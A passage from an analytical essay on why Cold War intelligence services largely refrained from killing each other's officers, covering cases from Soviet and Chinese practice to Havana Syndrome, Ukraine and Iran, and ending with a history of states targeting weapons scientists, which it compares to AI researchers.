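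In the usual account, the KGB then recalled Department V's officers from Western countries and broke up the department, because Lyalin could identify colleagues and describe their plans. Directorate S, the branch responsible for officers living abroad under false identities, later took over the department's work. Historians cannot yet check how far Lyalin's revelations caused the breakup. Miller reports that the FBI withheld 3,988 pages of its Lyalin file in full and that the British Foreign Office refused in September 2025 to release its files. Miller also criticises Kerbaj's book for missing or mistaken citations, so the details of Lyalin's London assignment need more caution than his dates of service.

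If the usual account is right and exposure forced the change, Soviet leaders need not have become more squeamish, and their later conduct suggests that they had not. The KGB supplied Wadi Haddad with weapons in 1975 and helped the Bulgarians murder Georgi Markov in 1978. According to a note in Mitrokhin's papers that Miller cites, it even assigned Haddad to find Lyalin. The KGB had lost many of its own specialists in violence but could still turn to proxies and allied services. Its contact with Haddad dated from 1968, however, so Lyalin's defection cannot have been the original reason for using him.

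Until the breakup in 1971, the KGB had a department with trained staff whose main targets were the United States and its allies. Afterwards its capacity was smaller, at least for a time. There is no proven killing of a CIA officer in either period. This rough comparison suggests that a lack of means was not the main reason the KGB spared CIA officers.

### Fear of war

For about two years during the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. Arbitter (2020), discussing the political scientist Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) in *Book Review*, notes that American intelligence knew and that American officials kept the Soviet secret. Publicity would have put both governments under pressure to escalate. Carson calls such behaviour collusion, and Lawfare explains that he mostly means tacit cooperation.

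Carson's work makes an unwritten understanding between the CIA and the KGB more believable. In Korea, two hostile governments each recognised a common interest, acted on it and relied on the other to do the same, apparently without negotiating. Yet they were hiding violence rather than preventing it. Americans and Soviets killed each other over Korea, but those deaths did not lead to war between the superpowers.

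One dead intelligence officer would probably not have been more dangerous than two years of air combat. Fear of a wider war gave Soviet and American leaders a reason to avoid a public murder, particularly during a crisis, but a much weaker reason to avoid a hidden one. That fear might even have made a hidden killing less risky for the side that carried it out, because the victim's government might prefer to say nothing. In the repeated game, q would then have to mean the chance that the rival both identifies the killer and responds. But the rival could still take revenge secretly, and the dead officer's colleagues would have had fewer reasons than a president to hold back.

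The growth of nuclear arsenals also explains the restraint poorly. If nuclear fear had been the main reason for it, the KGB and its predecessors should have been most willing to kill American intelligence officers in the late 1940s and early 1950s, before Moscow could do the United States much harm. But nobody has proved that they murdered one in those years. Andropov and Brezhnev approved Vint in 1970, when each superpower could destroy the other. They seem to have worried about being blamed rather than about nuclear war.

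### Norms and fellow feeling

According to a summary of Ward Thomas's research in the Lieber Institute's *State Practice in Assassination*, European states began to condemn assassination in the 17th century because they believed it damaged trust between sovereigns, violated a warrior's honour and was likely to cause disorder. In *Norms and Security* (2000), Thomas argues that great powers prohibited political assassination largely because the ban strengthened their position against weaker states and other opponents. A country with a large army benefits if everyone accepts war as legitimate but rejects assassination, which needs only a few determined people.

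The Soviet Union and the United States both had large armies, and both kept thousands of officials abroad whom an assassin could reach. Neither stood to benefit if embassy staff became targets. Thomas was writing mainly about leaders, but the reasoning also applies to officers with diplomatic cover. It explains less well why the CIA tried to kill Castro. If Washington had understood its long-term interest as Thomas describes it, it should have protected the norm in Havana as well as in Moscow. Presidents may have expected to keep the plots secret, and so to break the norm without weakening it.

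According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the norm against assassination survived repeated violations largely because states concealed their involvement or claimed a legal exemption such as self-defence, and so acknowledged that assassination was wrong. The KGB's disguised poisonings fit this explanation, but their concealment alone doesn't show that the KGB respected the norm, since a service that feared only retaliation would also hide its killings.

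Fellow feeling between rival officers is a weak explanation for decisions made by politicians. It existed, as Haviland Smith's friendship with Rem Krasilnikov shows, and it would have influenced individual officers. But Brezhnev had never been an intelligence officer, and Vint did not require any KGB officer to personally harm an American counterpart until the captive reached Syria.

Khokhlov is the best evidence of a Soviet officer refusing to go through with a killing, but the man he spared, Georgiy Okolovich, was an exile leader, and Khokhlov acted from conscience, not loyalty to a rival professional. On the American side, Yuri Nosenko's jailers showed no such loyalty to him, though they believed he was a serving KGB officer. The CIA also took part in the Phoenix Program in South Vietnam, which killed roughly 22,000 people by Trenta's account, so its officers had no general aversion to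 killing the other side's people in a war.

### Timing and targets

Ford's 1976 order, which publicly forbade American government employees to commit assassination, was an unintended test of whether fear of retaliation explained the KGB's restraint. If the KGB had spared CIA officers only because it expected the CIA to kill in return, its leaders should have felt safer about killing them after the order. They had plenty of targets, and they were still willing to help murder a Bulgarian exile in London. Yet there is no proven case of the KGB killing a CIA officer, before or after 1976.

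This counts against the narrow argument that fear of retaliatory killing deterred each side, though less than it first seems to. Andropov had little reason to take an American president's word, and the order was vague enough to justify his doubts. Only weeks before the order, Colby's officers had also told the KGB in Vienna that they would not tolerate attacks on their people. The United States could have answered a murder with mass expulsions, publicity or the end of some negotiation that Moscow wanted. Fear of those responses could still explain the restraint, since they would have been serious enough to deter a killing from which the KGB gained little.

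Any explanation has to include political control, because leaders on both sides decided the important cases and this kept ambitious or angry officers from starting a feud on their own. But control was not really a separate reason for restraint, since Eisenhower's officials and Brezhnev's both discussed killing people and sometimes approved it. It meant that what the leaders feared or wanted mattered more than the customs of the profession.

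Expulsion explains much of the restraint in Moscow, Washington and London, where the host government could remove an officer in days. In Beirut, neither the CIA nor the KGB could expel anyone. A service could expose a rival to the newspapers or the Lebanese authorities, but it could not count on the result. If expulsion had been the main substitute for violence, there should have been many more attacks on rival officers in Beirut and other third countries than in the host capitals. The one clear plot did come from there, which fits this explanation, but dozens of officers from both sides worked in such cities for decades, apparently without harming each other.

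The sceptics' point that killing an ordinary officer had little value best explains that wider pattern. It applies in every city and decade, and it does not depend on a treaty, friendship or nuclear weapons. Killing a known officer would even have set back the KGB, which would then have had to identify his successor.

Vint looks like the exception that this reasoning would predict. In the repeated game, the target's knowledge made g high and the use of Haddad's men made q low. One plan is thin evidence for a general theory, and several other explanations could easily fit it. But Andropov's reported arguments were about information and blame, the two quantities the calculation depends on.

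No American equivalent of Vint has come to light, even though KGB officers in Beirut must have known as much about Soviet operations as the CIA's man knew about American ones. The CIA may have feared retaliation or respected a rule, but a simpler possibility is that it had less need to kidnap anyone. Deryabin, Khokhlov, Golitsyn, Nosenko and Lyalin all defected to the West and talked for months or years, while very few CIA officers defected to the Soviet side. The CIA could therefore learn from defectors much of what Andropov hoped to force out of a captive.

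## Whether other services held back, and whether it lasted after 1991

China held two CIA officers from 1952 until the early 1970s but did not kill them, although they lacked nearly everything that might have protected a CIA officer in Moscow. They had no diplomatic immunity, and the US government denied that they worked for the CIA. The United States and China had no embassies in each other's capitals, so neither could expel the other's spies, and in 1952 their armies were fighting each other in Korea.

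### Downey and Fecteau

John Downey and Richard Fecteau were CIA paramilitary officers, whose job was to support armed operations. On 29 November 1952 they flew into Manchuria to pick up a courier from a team of Chinese agents whom Downey had trained. The plane was to fly low, hook a line attached to the courier's harness and winch him aboard. Chinese security forces had already captured the team and used it to set a trap, according to *Two CIA Prisoners in China, 1952–73* (Dujmovic, 2006), a history for the CIA based largely on classified files. Two hidden anti-aircraft guns opened fire as the plane came in. Both pilots, who worked for an airline the CIA secretly owned, died.

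Interrogators kept the two survivors apart, put them in leg irons and questioned them for up to 24 hours at a stretch. They threatened torture and execution, but according to Dujmovic they never physically tortured the men or beat them after the initial capture. Downey admitted on the sixteenth day that he worked for the CIA. Fecteau claimed a shorter career than he'd had, and when his captors demanded the names of his CIA classmates, he gave them the names of players on his college football team.

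For two years nobody outside China knew that either man was alive, as the interrogators often reminded them. The CIA declared them presumed dead in December 1953. China could have shot both with almost no risk that anyone would find out, so fear of retaliation cannot explain why it didn't. It more likely kept them alive because they knew about CIA operations and because, after a secret military tribunal convicted them in November 1954, it could show them off as captured spies. Downey, who had expected to die, was relieved to receive a life sentence. Dujmovic's account comes from the American side, and Chinese records might give other reasons for sparing the men.

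The two men spent much longer in prison because they had no recognised status. In 1955 China released captured American airmen but kept Downey and Fecteau, arguing that their mission had nothing to do with the Korean War. Washington still claimed they were civilian Army employees whose plane had strayed, and refused to bargain. At least one American agency thought China had a good case in international law. Fecteau came home in December 1971 and Downey 15 months later, as relations between the two countries improved.

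The CIA's Chinese agents fared much worse. Of the 212 it dropped into China under the same programme, 101 died and 111 were captured, according to China Law & Policy's *The Human Toll of a Cold War*. Some of the dead may have been killed in fighting, so the figures don't show how many China executed.

A third American, Hugh Redmond, worked for the CIA while posing as a businessman and spent nearly 20 years in a Chinese prison, where he insisted he only sold ice cream machines. In April 1970 China announced that he had killed himself with an American-made razor. It sent back only his cremated remains, so no American doctor could examine the body, and IrishCentral calls his death a mystery. The treatment of Downey and Fecteau therefore doesn't prove that China never killed a CIA officer.

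### The Chinese agents killed after 2010

By 2010 the United States and China had long exchanged diplomats, and CIA officers could work in Beijing from the American embassy, but their agents had no such cover. Former American officials told The New York Times (in a report reprinted by The Irish Times as *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*) that China killed at least a dozen of these agents between late 2010 and the end of 2012, and killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 in all. Three of the officials said one man was shot in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building.

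Other former officials put the number of executions higher, at around 30, according to Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018). They also said that every agent China detained in that period was eventually killed, which contradicts the earlier report that some went to prison. All these numbers come from anonymous Americans.

American investigators disagreed about how China had found the agents. Some suspected a traitor inside the CIA, and others thought the Chinese had broken into the system the agency used to communicate with its sources. A third explanation was carelessness by CIA officers in Beijing. Some FBI agents believed that the officers too often took the same routes to the same meeting places. Former officials said that some officers met sources in a restaurant where Chinese intelligence had planted microphones and employed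 the waiters.

If the third explanation is at least partly right, Chinese intelligence knew who some of the CIA officers were and could easily have reached them. No report of the affair mentions an attack on any of them. Immunity would explain this, but so would a wish to follow them to other agents. The CIA was recruiting Chinese officials again by 2025, and The Diplomat's *The CIA Is Making a New Push to Recruit Chinese Officials* (2025) reports that Chinese courts still harshly punished those who were caught.

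Nobody from the CIA or China's Ministry of State Security is known to have described an agreement like the one Jack Devine remembers with the Russians. The closest thing is a journalist's remark about a kidnapping. In 2016, Chinese officers reportedly seized a suspected American intelligence operative on a street in Chengdu, where he worked from the American consulate, and held him for a time. Axios' *How the U.S.-China consulate closures could impact espionage* (2020) called this "a significant violation of the unofficial rules of the game", but doesn't say who accepted those rules.

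Some mutual restraint developed on the roads of Beijing. An American embassy officer, in an oral history published by ADST, a diplomats' association, recalled slowing down at traffic lights so that the Chinese car following him could keep up. Its driver stopped tailgating and was always polite. Colleagues who enjoyed losing their followers had more trouble. The two drivers needed no agreement or even a conversation because each could see at once how the other behaved, but rival services can't read each other's behavior as quickly or clearly from a secret killing.

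China's conduct suggests that a service can refrain from killing rival officers without an understanding, and even without much fear of retaliation. Diplomatic cover greatly affected how long a captured officer was held. An officer without it could be held for 20 years, while the man in Chengdu, who had it, was apparently held for hours or days.

### Russia after the Soviet Union

In 1992 the new Russian ambassador in Washington, Vladimir Lukin, asked CIA director Robert Gates at a dinner when the two sides would "make some new rules for spying on each other", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spies Who Won't Come in From the Cold War*. Gates was cautiously interested and suggested that he speak to the head of Russian intelligence. A senior CIA official said that the services had not held even preliminary talks about such rules because the subject was too sensitive.

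The same article quotes Roy Godson, an intelligence scholar at Georgetown University, as saying that Washington and Moscow had a long-standing unwritten agreement not to physically harm each other's "agents", by which he presumably meant officers. Godson spoke 26 years before Devine's interview, and also before the arrest of Vladimir Galkin, so the idea was not invented for either occasion. He did not say where the agreement came from, and he was not a party to it.

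If the agreement existed in 1992, the shooting of a CIA officer the following summer may have broken it.

### Freddie Woodruff

On 8 August 1993, a single bullet hit Freddie Woodruff in the head as he rode in the back of a car outside Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia. He was officially a political officer at the American embassy, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Takes On a New Client*, he was a senior CIA officer helping to train Georgians in anti-terrorism work. The driver, Eldar Gogoladze, was the security chief of Georgia's leader, Eduard Shevardnadze.

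The Georgian authorities quickly arrested Anzor Sharmaidze, a 21-year-old former soldier, and said he had fired at random while drunk. A court sentenced him to 15 years. Washington accepted in 1994 that the killing was random, The Moscow Times reported in *Agent Shooting 'Random'*. But Sharmaidze had withdrawn his confession, saying he had made it under torture, and witnesses later said they had been tortured into accusing him. Georgia released him in 2008 without clearing him. In 2013 its justice minister told The New York Times, in *New Look at a C.I.A. Officer's Death*, that investigators had never handled the case properly.

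The case against Sharmaidze is weak, but the case against Moscow is not strong either. In 1996 Georgia's security minister, Shota Kviraya, accused his predecessor, Igor Giorgadze, of arranging the murder on Russian orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Accused of Slaying American* (1996) repeated the accusation from a Russian newspaper, along with the Russian foreign intelligence service's reply that it was "groundless". Kviraya had political reasons to blame Giorgadze. Georgia had charged Giorgadze over a car bomb attack on Shevardnadze, and he had fled, reportedly to Moscow. According to The Spokesman-Review (1996), Kviraya also implicated Gogoladze, the driver.

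Michael Pullara, a Texas lawyer who had known Woodruff's family since childhood, spent years on the case and wrote a book about it. He thinks Aldrich Ames, who was still secretly working for Moscow, gave the Russians information about Woodruff. Ames had visited Woodruff in Tbilisi shortly before the shooting. Pullara says the GRU then killed Woodruff as a favour to former KGB men. Bill Lofgren, who ran the CIA's operations in the former Soviet Union at the time, disagreed. VICE's *The Quest to Pin the 90s Murder of a CIA Agent* quotes him as saying, "We found no hidden hand in the killing of Freddie. None."

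Pullara told VICE that the killers wanted people to notice the killing and be afraid. Such a message fails if the other government publicly calls the death an accident. Washington might have known more than it admitted, and it had some reason to avoid a quarrel. CIA director James Woolsey flew to Tbilisi to collect the body. He came from Moscow, where he had reportedly been discussing cooperation against terrorism and drug trafficking with his Russian counterpart. That is a possible motive for silence, but not evidence of a cover-up.

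Woodruff's death is still the most plausible case of a Russian killing of a CIA officer, but nobody has proved that Russia was responsible. If the GRU did kill him, his position at the embassy did not protect him, because immunity is of little use against an ambush by killers who expect not to be identified.

### Havana Syndrome

Russian operatives poisoned Alexander Litvinenko in 2006 and Sergei Skripal in 2018, but both men were former officers who had changed sides. The claim that Russia has also injured serving American officers is far less certain.

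The first reports of Havana Syndrome came in December 2016, when a CIA officer under diplomatic cover in Havana described headaches, dizziness and strange sensations of sound and pressure at home. By February, nearly every officer in the small CIA station had similar complaints, according to the Belfer Center's *Havana Syndrome* (2021). Cuban intelligence had regularly harassed Americans there but had never physically hurt them. Reports later came from China, Europe and Washington, and eventually more than 1,400 people believed they were affected.

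Marc Polymeropoulos, a senior CIA officer, fell ill in a Moscow hotel in December 2017. He was visiting openly to meet Russian intelligence and says he had no secret work there. He told the BBC that he woke with his head spinning and his ears ringing, and that he had never been so frightened, even under fire. Constant migraines ended his career in 2019. The BBC's *Is Russia targeting CIA spies with secret weapons?* noted that a deliberate attack would violate "an unspoken agreement" between spy services not to physically harm each other's personnel. Russia denied having such weapons.

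The medical evidence is mixed. In 2020 a panel of the American National Academies of Sciences judged that pulsed radio energy, which includes microwaves, was the most plausible explanation for some cases. Doctors at a military hospital diagnosed Polymeropoulos with a traumatic brain injury. But a later study by the National Institutes of Health found no brain injury on MRI scans and no biological abnormality in the patients it examined. Even if microwaves caused some of the symptoms, Russia might have been trying to collect data from phones or computers without caring whom it hurt, much as the Soviets seem to have done with the beam they aimed at the Moscow embassy. Polymeropoulos at first assumed something like this, but later came to believe that the Russians had deliberately used a weapon.

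The case against Russia rests largely on where its officers were. The CIA reportedly used mobile phone data to place Russian intelligence officers close to Americans who fell ill in Poland, Georgia, Australia and Taiwan. Regenstein (2024), who believes Russia was responsible, writes in *Havana Syndrome* that in two incidents the officers were in the same hotel as the Americans at the time. Suarez (2026) reports in *Ten Years After Havana* that a more recent book by the 60 Minutes producers Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados points to the travels of the GRU's Unit 29155.

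This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Russian intelligence officers follow CIA officers as part of their job. They would often be in the same city, and sometimes the same hotel, without attacking anyone. With more than a thousand reported cases, investigators should expect some matches by chance. A comparison with trips on which CIA officers stayed healthy would help, but nobody has published one. In late 2021 American officials told The New York Times that they had no intercepted messages, defectors or sources inside Russia that linked Russia to the illnesses.

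In assessments published in March 2023 and January 2025, American intelligence agencies concluded that a foreign adversary was "very unlikely" to be responsible. They suggested existing medical conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors as causes instead. The second assessment was not unanimous, as two of the seven agencies involved had moved closer to the attack theory. One of them saw a roughly even chance that a foreign state had used a new weapon against a small number of people.

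On 11 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, withdrew both assessments. Her office said the analysts had left out evidence, misdescribed sources and relied on an "ethically flawed medical study", according to Nava (2026), in *Outgoing DNI Tulsi Gabbard rescinds 'ethically flawed' Biden-era Havana Syndrome findings*. These are serious criticisms of how the agencies reached their conclusion, but withdrawing the judgement that an attack was very unlikely does not show that one happened.

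The government has nevertheless moved towards the attack theory. In July 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had paid affected personnel nearly $3 million, and it renamed its investigators the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team, as *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026) reports. According to CBS News' *Lawmakers allege federal agencies downplayed medical symptoms of "Havana syndrome"*, a House committee in December accused the intelligence agencies of spending years playing down the cases, but agencies could have treated sick employees badly even if no one had attacked them.

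*Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies Hired to Investigate* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government task force on the illnesses includes Anomaly 6, a phone-tracking company that has boasted it can pinpoint CIA and National Security Agency officials. If a private company can do that, a hostile service probably can too. Mitrokhin's notes on Operation Vint describe men watching one American and his poodle, work that would now need far fewer people. Phone data may also help investigators find the watchers, so it is not clear which side gains more.

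### What Burns told the Russians

William Burns, the CIA's director, raised the illnesses on a visit to Moscow in 2021. He told Russian officials that causing severe brain injuries to American personnel was out of bounds for their spy services, and that there would be consequences if Russia proved responsible. Regenstein takes this from a New York Times report based on people who knew about the conversations. President Biden had already mentioned the matter to Vladimir Putin in Geneva that year. Burns apparently raised it again with Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, in Ankara in November 2022.

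Burns's warning closely resembles the one William Colby's officers gave the KGB in Vienna after Richard Welch's murder. In both cases the Americans made a threat without knowing whether Moscow was to blame. Burns seems to have gone further by describing a limit that Russian intelligence ought to recognise. If the report is accurate, it is the clearest sign that a serving CIA director thought such a limit existed, or at least thought it worth asserting. The Russians denied involvement and are not reported to have accepted or disputed the limit.

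Regenstein suggests that Burns may have stopped the attacks, because Regenstein knew of no publicly reported incident after the Ankara meeting. That would be strong evidence that private warnings work if attacks had caused the illnesses. Reports could also have declined because the illnesses were getting less attention, or because the agencies were telling staff that an enemy was probably not to blame.

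Uncertainty about the culprit restrained the American response. The Belfer Center reports that Pentagon officials in the first Trump administration informally discussed harsher measures against GRU officers, but many were unwilling to risk an escalation without more confidence that Russia was responsible. Such caution prevents retaliation against the wrong country, but it also protects whichever country is guilty. Ten years after the first case, Washington was still not sure enough to act.

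### Ukraine and Russia

Ukrainian and Russian intelligence services do kill each other's officers. On 27 June 2017, a car bomb in Kyiv killed Colonel Maksym Shapoval of Ukrainian military intelligence, and Ukrainian officials blamed Russia. On 10 July 2025, a gunman shot dead Colonel Ivan Voronych of the Security Service of Ukraine, also in Kyiv. Three days later, the service said it had killed two suspects working for the FSB when they resisted arrest.

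Russian officers have also been targets. Nikita Klenkov, an officer in a GRU special forces unit, was shot dead near Moscow in October 2024, and Ukrainian military intelligence publicised his death. In February 2026 a gunman in Moscow wounded Lieutenant General Vladimir Alekseyev, the GRU's first deputy chief. Russia accused Ukraine, which denied involvement. Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, the most famous victim of Ukraine's campaign, commanded troops responsible for defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and was not an intelligence officer. Most public information about these attacks comes from the two governments, and each has good reason to exaggerate its own successes and the other's guilt.

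The war between Russia and Ukraine removed most of the reasons the CIA and KGB had for not killing each other's officers. Ukraine broke off diplomatic relations in February 2022, so neither side had embassy staff left to expel. Killing an officer who helps choose targets or run sabotage also achieves more than killing one who recruits clerks. Most importantly, once the killing has begun and each service expects the other to continue regardless, it gains little by holding back on any one occasion.

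The two services are roughly equal in their ability to hurt each other, but this has not made them stop. Such equality may help preserve an existing restraint, but it did not create one here.

As far as anyone can show, the war in Ukraine has not ended the restraint between Russia and the United States. Washington has given Ukraine intelligence and weapons throughout, and there is no proven case of Russia killing a CIA officer in response. Moscow armed the forces fighting American soldiers in Vietnam, and Washington armed those fighting Soviet soldiers in Afghanistan in the 1980s. The two powers did not start killing each other's intelligence officers in either war.

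### Iran

The United States and Iran are directly at war. On 23 October 2026 Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as Director of National Intelligence, sent Secretary of State Marco Rubio a memo saying that Iran had "substantially increased efforts to target U.S. personnel" (Gardenswartz, 2026, *New memo to Secretary Marco Rubio warns Iran is working to target*). CBS News reported in *Iran has "increased efforts to target U.S. personnel," intel chief warns* that Iranian plots had "reached advanced stages". Anastasakos (2026), in *Leaked Intel Memo Reveals Chilling Threat to Americans*, quotes Clayton's phrase "lethal plotting efforts" from the leaked text.

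"Personnel" could mean soldiers, diplomats or intelligence officers, so the memo is not evidence of a campaign against the CIA in particular. The memo is also one side's wartime warning about what the other side was planning, and does not show that Iran had carried out a killing.

Iran's position differs from the Soviet Union's in ways that make such plots more likely. It has no embassy in Washington whose staff the Americans could expel. Its air force cannot bomb American cities as American and Israeli aircraft have bombed Iran, but a few gunmen could reach an American official abroad. Ward Thomas's argument that a ban on assassination mostly benefits strong states fits Iran well, because a ban would take away one of its few means of striking back. Iran has also already lost its supreme leader to an Israeli attack that used American intelligence. A threat to start killing Iranian officials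 would now do little to deter Iran, although a promise to stop might still influence it.

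## When states have killed scientists

AI researchers resemble weapons scientists more than they resemble spies. Most work in their own country without diplomatic status, and a rival government would fear what they might build more than what they might steal. States have treated each other's weapons scientists much worse than the CIA and the KGB treated each other's officers, though apparently not when both states were superpowers.

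### American and Soviet scientists

In *Assassination as Non-Proliferation* (2012), the historian Wellerstein could not think of a nuclear scientist who was assassinated or kidnapped during the Cold War, except possibly one who worked for Iraq. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, by the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, reports nearly 100 cases of states targeting nuclear scientists between 1944 and 2025, and names the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and Israel among those responsible. The count includes scientists who were captured or threatened, and Allied and Soviet forces rounded up many German scientists at the end of the Second World War. Jordan and Whitlark describe no case in which one superpower killed the other's scientists. No well-attested case involving rocket engineers has come to light either.

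American officials did not assume that their scientists were safe. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, gave bodyguards to about half a dozen of his key people. In early 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the programme, worried that the Soviets might kidnap or kill scientists at conferences in Europe, and it began to review trips there by anyone who knew its most secret data. When the physicist Niels Bohr invited nearly two dozen such people to Copenhagen, officials were ready to have the State Department stop them if too many tried to go. As far as Wellerstein knows, this was never necessary. The commission was thinking partly of a Soviet invasion, so its fears are weak evidence of what Moscow would have done in peacetime, but they suggest that its security staff knew of no rule protecting scientists.

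The most likely reasons for restraint are practical. In the 1940s the Manhattan Project's scientists were more useful to the Soviet Union alive, because Klaus Fuchs and others were passing it the secrets of the bomb. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, both countries had nuclear weapons, and no assassination could have changed that. Both soon employed so many physicists and engineers that a few deaths would have made little difference. Each could also have retaliated for a murder by attacking the other's laboratories. No known document shows leaders on either side weighing these points, so these reasons are inferred from the circumstances.

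### Moe Berg and Werner Heisenberg

The Americans had earlier come close to killing a German scientist. In the autumn of 1942 Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe, physicists who had left Europe for the United States, suggested kidnapping Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, during a visit to Switzerland because they feared he was building a bomb for Hitler. Officials ignored the idea until the end of 1943, when Bohr, who had received a sketch from Heisenberg, convinced Groves that it was evidence of a German bomb project. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work at Los Alamos, assured Groves that the sketch did not show a workable weapon, but Groves still went to the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the forerunner of the CIA.

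The nuclear policy specialist Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, retells a story from a book by Thomas Powers. The OSS first planned to kidnap Heisenberg, and its men were to kill him if the Germans were about to catch them. It dropped that plan, then learned in November 1944 that he would soon lecture in Zurich.

On 18 December Moe Berg, a retired baseball catcher who had joined the OSS, sat in the lecture hall with a pistol in his pocket. Accounts of his orders differ. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says he was to shoot Heisenberg if he found any sign that the Germans were working on a bomb. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Baseball Player-Turned-Spy Who Went Undercover*, he was to shoot only if they seemed close to building one. Germany did have a nuclear research programme, so under the first version of the orders, almost any honest remark Heisenberg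 made about it could have led Berg to shoot him.

The OSS left the judgement to Berg, whose German was rusty and who had no formal training in physics. His biographer Nicholas Dawidoff thinks he probably judged by the other scientists' faces. Nobody looked alarmed, and Berg did not shoot. At a dinner later that week, Berg heard Heisenberg lament that Germany would lose the war, which ended American interest in killing Heisenberg.

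His death would have achieved nothing, since Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Bethe said in 1993 that by 1944 "we knew pretty well that not much was going on". Groves had repeatedly played down such reports. The scholar Joshua Rovner, quoted in *Book Review Roundtable*, explains that a false alarm seemed to do little harm, while missing a real German bomb could have been catastrophic. Officials who reason this way will sometimes order the death of a scientist who poses no threat.

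### Egypt, Iraq and Gerald Bull

In 1962 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, began targeting German engineers who were helping Egypt build missiles. Heinz Krug, whose company bought parts for the project, disappeared in Munich that September. Tobey, citing a history by Ian Black and Benny Morris, says the Mossad killed Krug and tried to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert who had worked on Germany's V-2 rocket. Historians attribute the campaign to Israel with some confidence, although no court has established what happened to Krug.

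The Mossad also used threats. In March 1963 Swiss authorities arrested two men for trying to intimidate an engineer's daughter, and the scandal helped end the career of the Mossad's chief, Isser Harel. West Germany later drew many of the engineers home with offers of work. These offers may have contributed as much as the violence to the Egyptian project's decline.

Yahya El-Meshad, the Egyptian scientist who led Iraq's nuclear programme, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel room in June 1980. The police never identified the killer. People often suspect the Mossad, but Wellerstein thought the method didn't sound like its work. That year, according to Georgia Tech, the Mossad allegedly bombed the home and firm of an Italian engineer, Mario Fiorelli, to warn other Europeans against working for Iraq.

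Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, was designing an enormous gun for Iraq when someone shot him outside his Brussels apartment in March 1990. The killer left $20,000 in Bull's pocket, so the authorities ruled out robbery. Many writers blame Israel, but nobody has stood trial. Bull had reportedly advised both Iran and Iraq, so other governments may have had a motive.

### Iran

Between January 2010 and January 2012 attackers killed four men connected with Iran's nuclear programme and wounded Fereydoon Abbasi, who soon afterwards became head of the country's atomic energy agency. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's secret work on a bomb. Iran variously blamed Israel, the United States and Britain for the earlier attacks. Tobey wrote that all three denied involvement. A later press report quoted by Law in Action said that Israel had neither confirmed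 nor denied its part in the five deaths. *Killing the 'brain trust'*, a Washington Post investigation (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026), states outright that Israel had killed Iranian scientists before 2025, "but always with deniability". Israel was very probably responsible for the killings, though it has never accounted for each one.

Other counts for the years before June 2025 are as high as six or even ten. The counts may differ partly because some include Ardeshir Hosseinpour, who died in 2007, reportedly from gas. Warrior Maven's *Did Israel Kill Scientists in an Attempt to Eliminate Iran's Nuclear Program* lists the conflicting claims about his death. Two publications blamed the Mossad, the Iranian government denied it, and his sister later accused Iran's own Revolutionary Guard.

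The day after it began striking Iran in June 2025, Israel announced that it had killed nine senior nuclear scientists, and it later named eleven. An Israeli commander told Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) that planners had started with roughly 100 scientists and picked the most valuable.

Higher death tolls include people Israel may not have been targeting. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identified 19 dead, eight of them only from Iranian media. It found no link between those eight and the weapons programme. One was the wife of a scientist on Israel's list, and another was a prominent AI expert who may have died only because of an explosion in a neighbouring building.

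The strikes hit homes, so neighbours and relatives also died. Mekhennet and colleagues verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes. The dead in one apartment block included a two-month-old baby. An attack on Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber on the first night missed him and killed his 17-year-old son. Eleven days later Israel killed Saber, and the reporters verified 15 civilian deaths in that strike. A local resident told them Saber had come for his son's mourning ceremony.

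The killings resumed in the war that began on 28 February 2026. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, the first strikes killed the head of SPND, the defence ministry organisation that Israel and the United States accuse of nuclear weapons research. On 12 March Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Israel had killed a senior nuclear scientist and targeted several others. Twelve days later he announced the deaths of "two more", according to DefenseMirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026). Netanyahu's figures are one side's wartime claims, and no reliable total for 2026 has appeared. Iran does not deny losing scientists, and in October its state television honoured those killed in both wars for their contributions to nuclear technology and artificial intelligence, according to Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026).

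### Whether the killings worked

Officials who fear leaks tell each engineer in a secret weapons programme only what he needs to know, so a few people hold much of the knowledge. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that this made Iran's losses in June 2025 serious. Nine of the eleven men on Israel's list had worked on the Amad Plan, Iran's bomb project until 2003, and six had been senior managers at SPND. Israel also destroyed a copy of the project's archive and warned a much larger group of scientists over social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. Dawn quoted Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, as saying the deaths had set the programme back by "quite a number of years".

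A few deaths might have delayed the Manhattan Project, but only if the killer had chosen the right people and the right time. Wellerstein thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by August 1945 if someone had killed Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence in 1943 or 1944. They knew a great deal that nobody had written down, and they kept up the morale of thousands of others. In 1941 there would still have been time to find other leaders, and by July 1945 the work was nearly done.

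Tobey doubts that an outsider could do this. A nuclear weapons programme has hundreds of key people, and an attacker must predict whose skills it will need next. That person may be a technician rather than a famous professor. Manhattan Project scientists had studied with Heisenberg but still overestimated his role in the German effort. Tobey thinks that if Groves had died, the army would very likely have found another hard-driving manager. He and Wellerstein disagree less than they seem to, because a manager may be easier to replace than someone like Oppenheimer.

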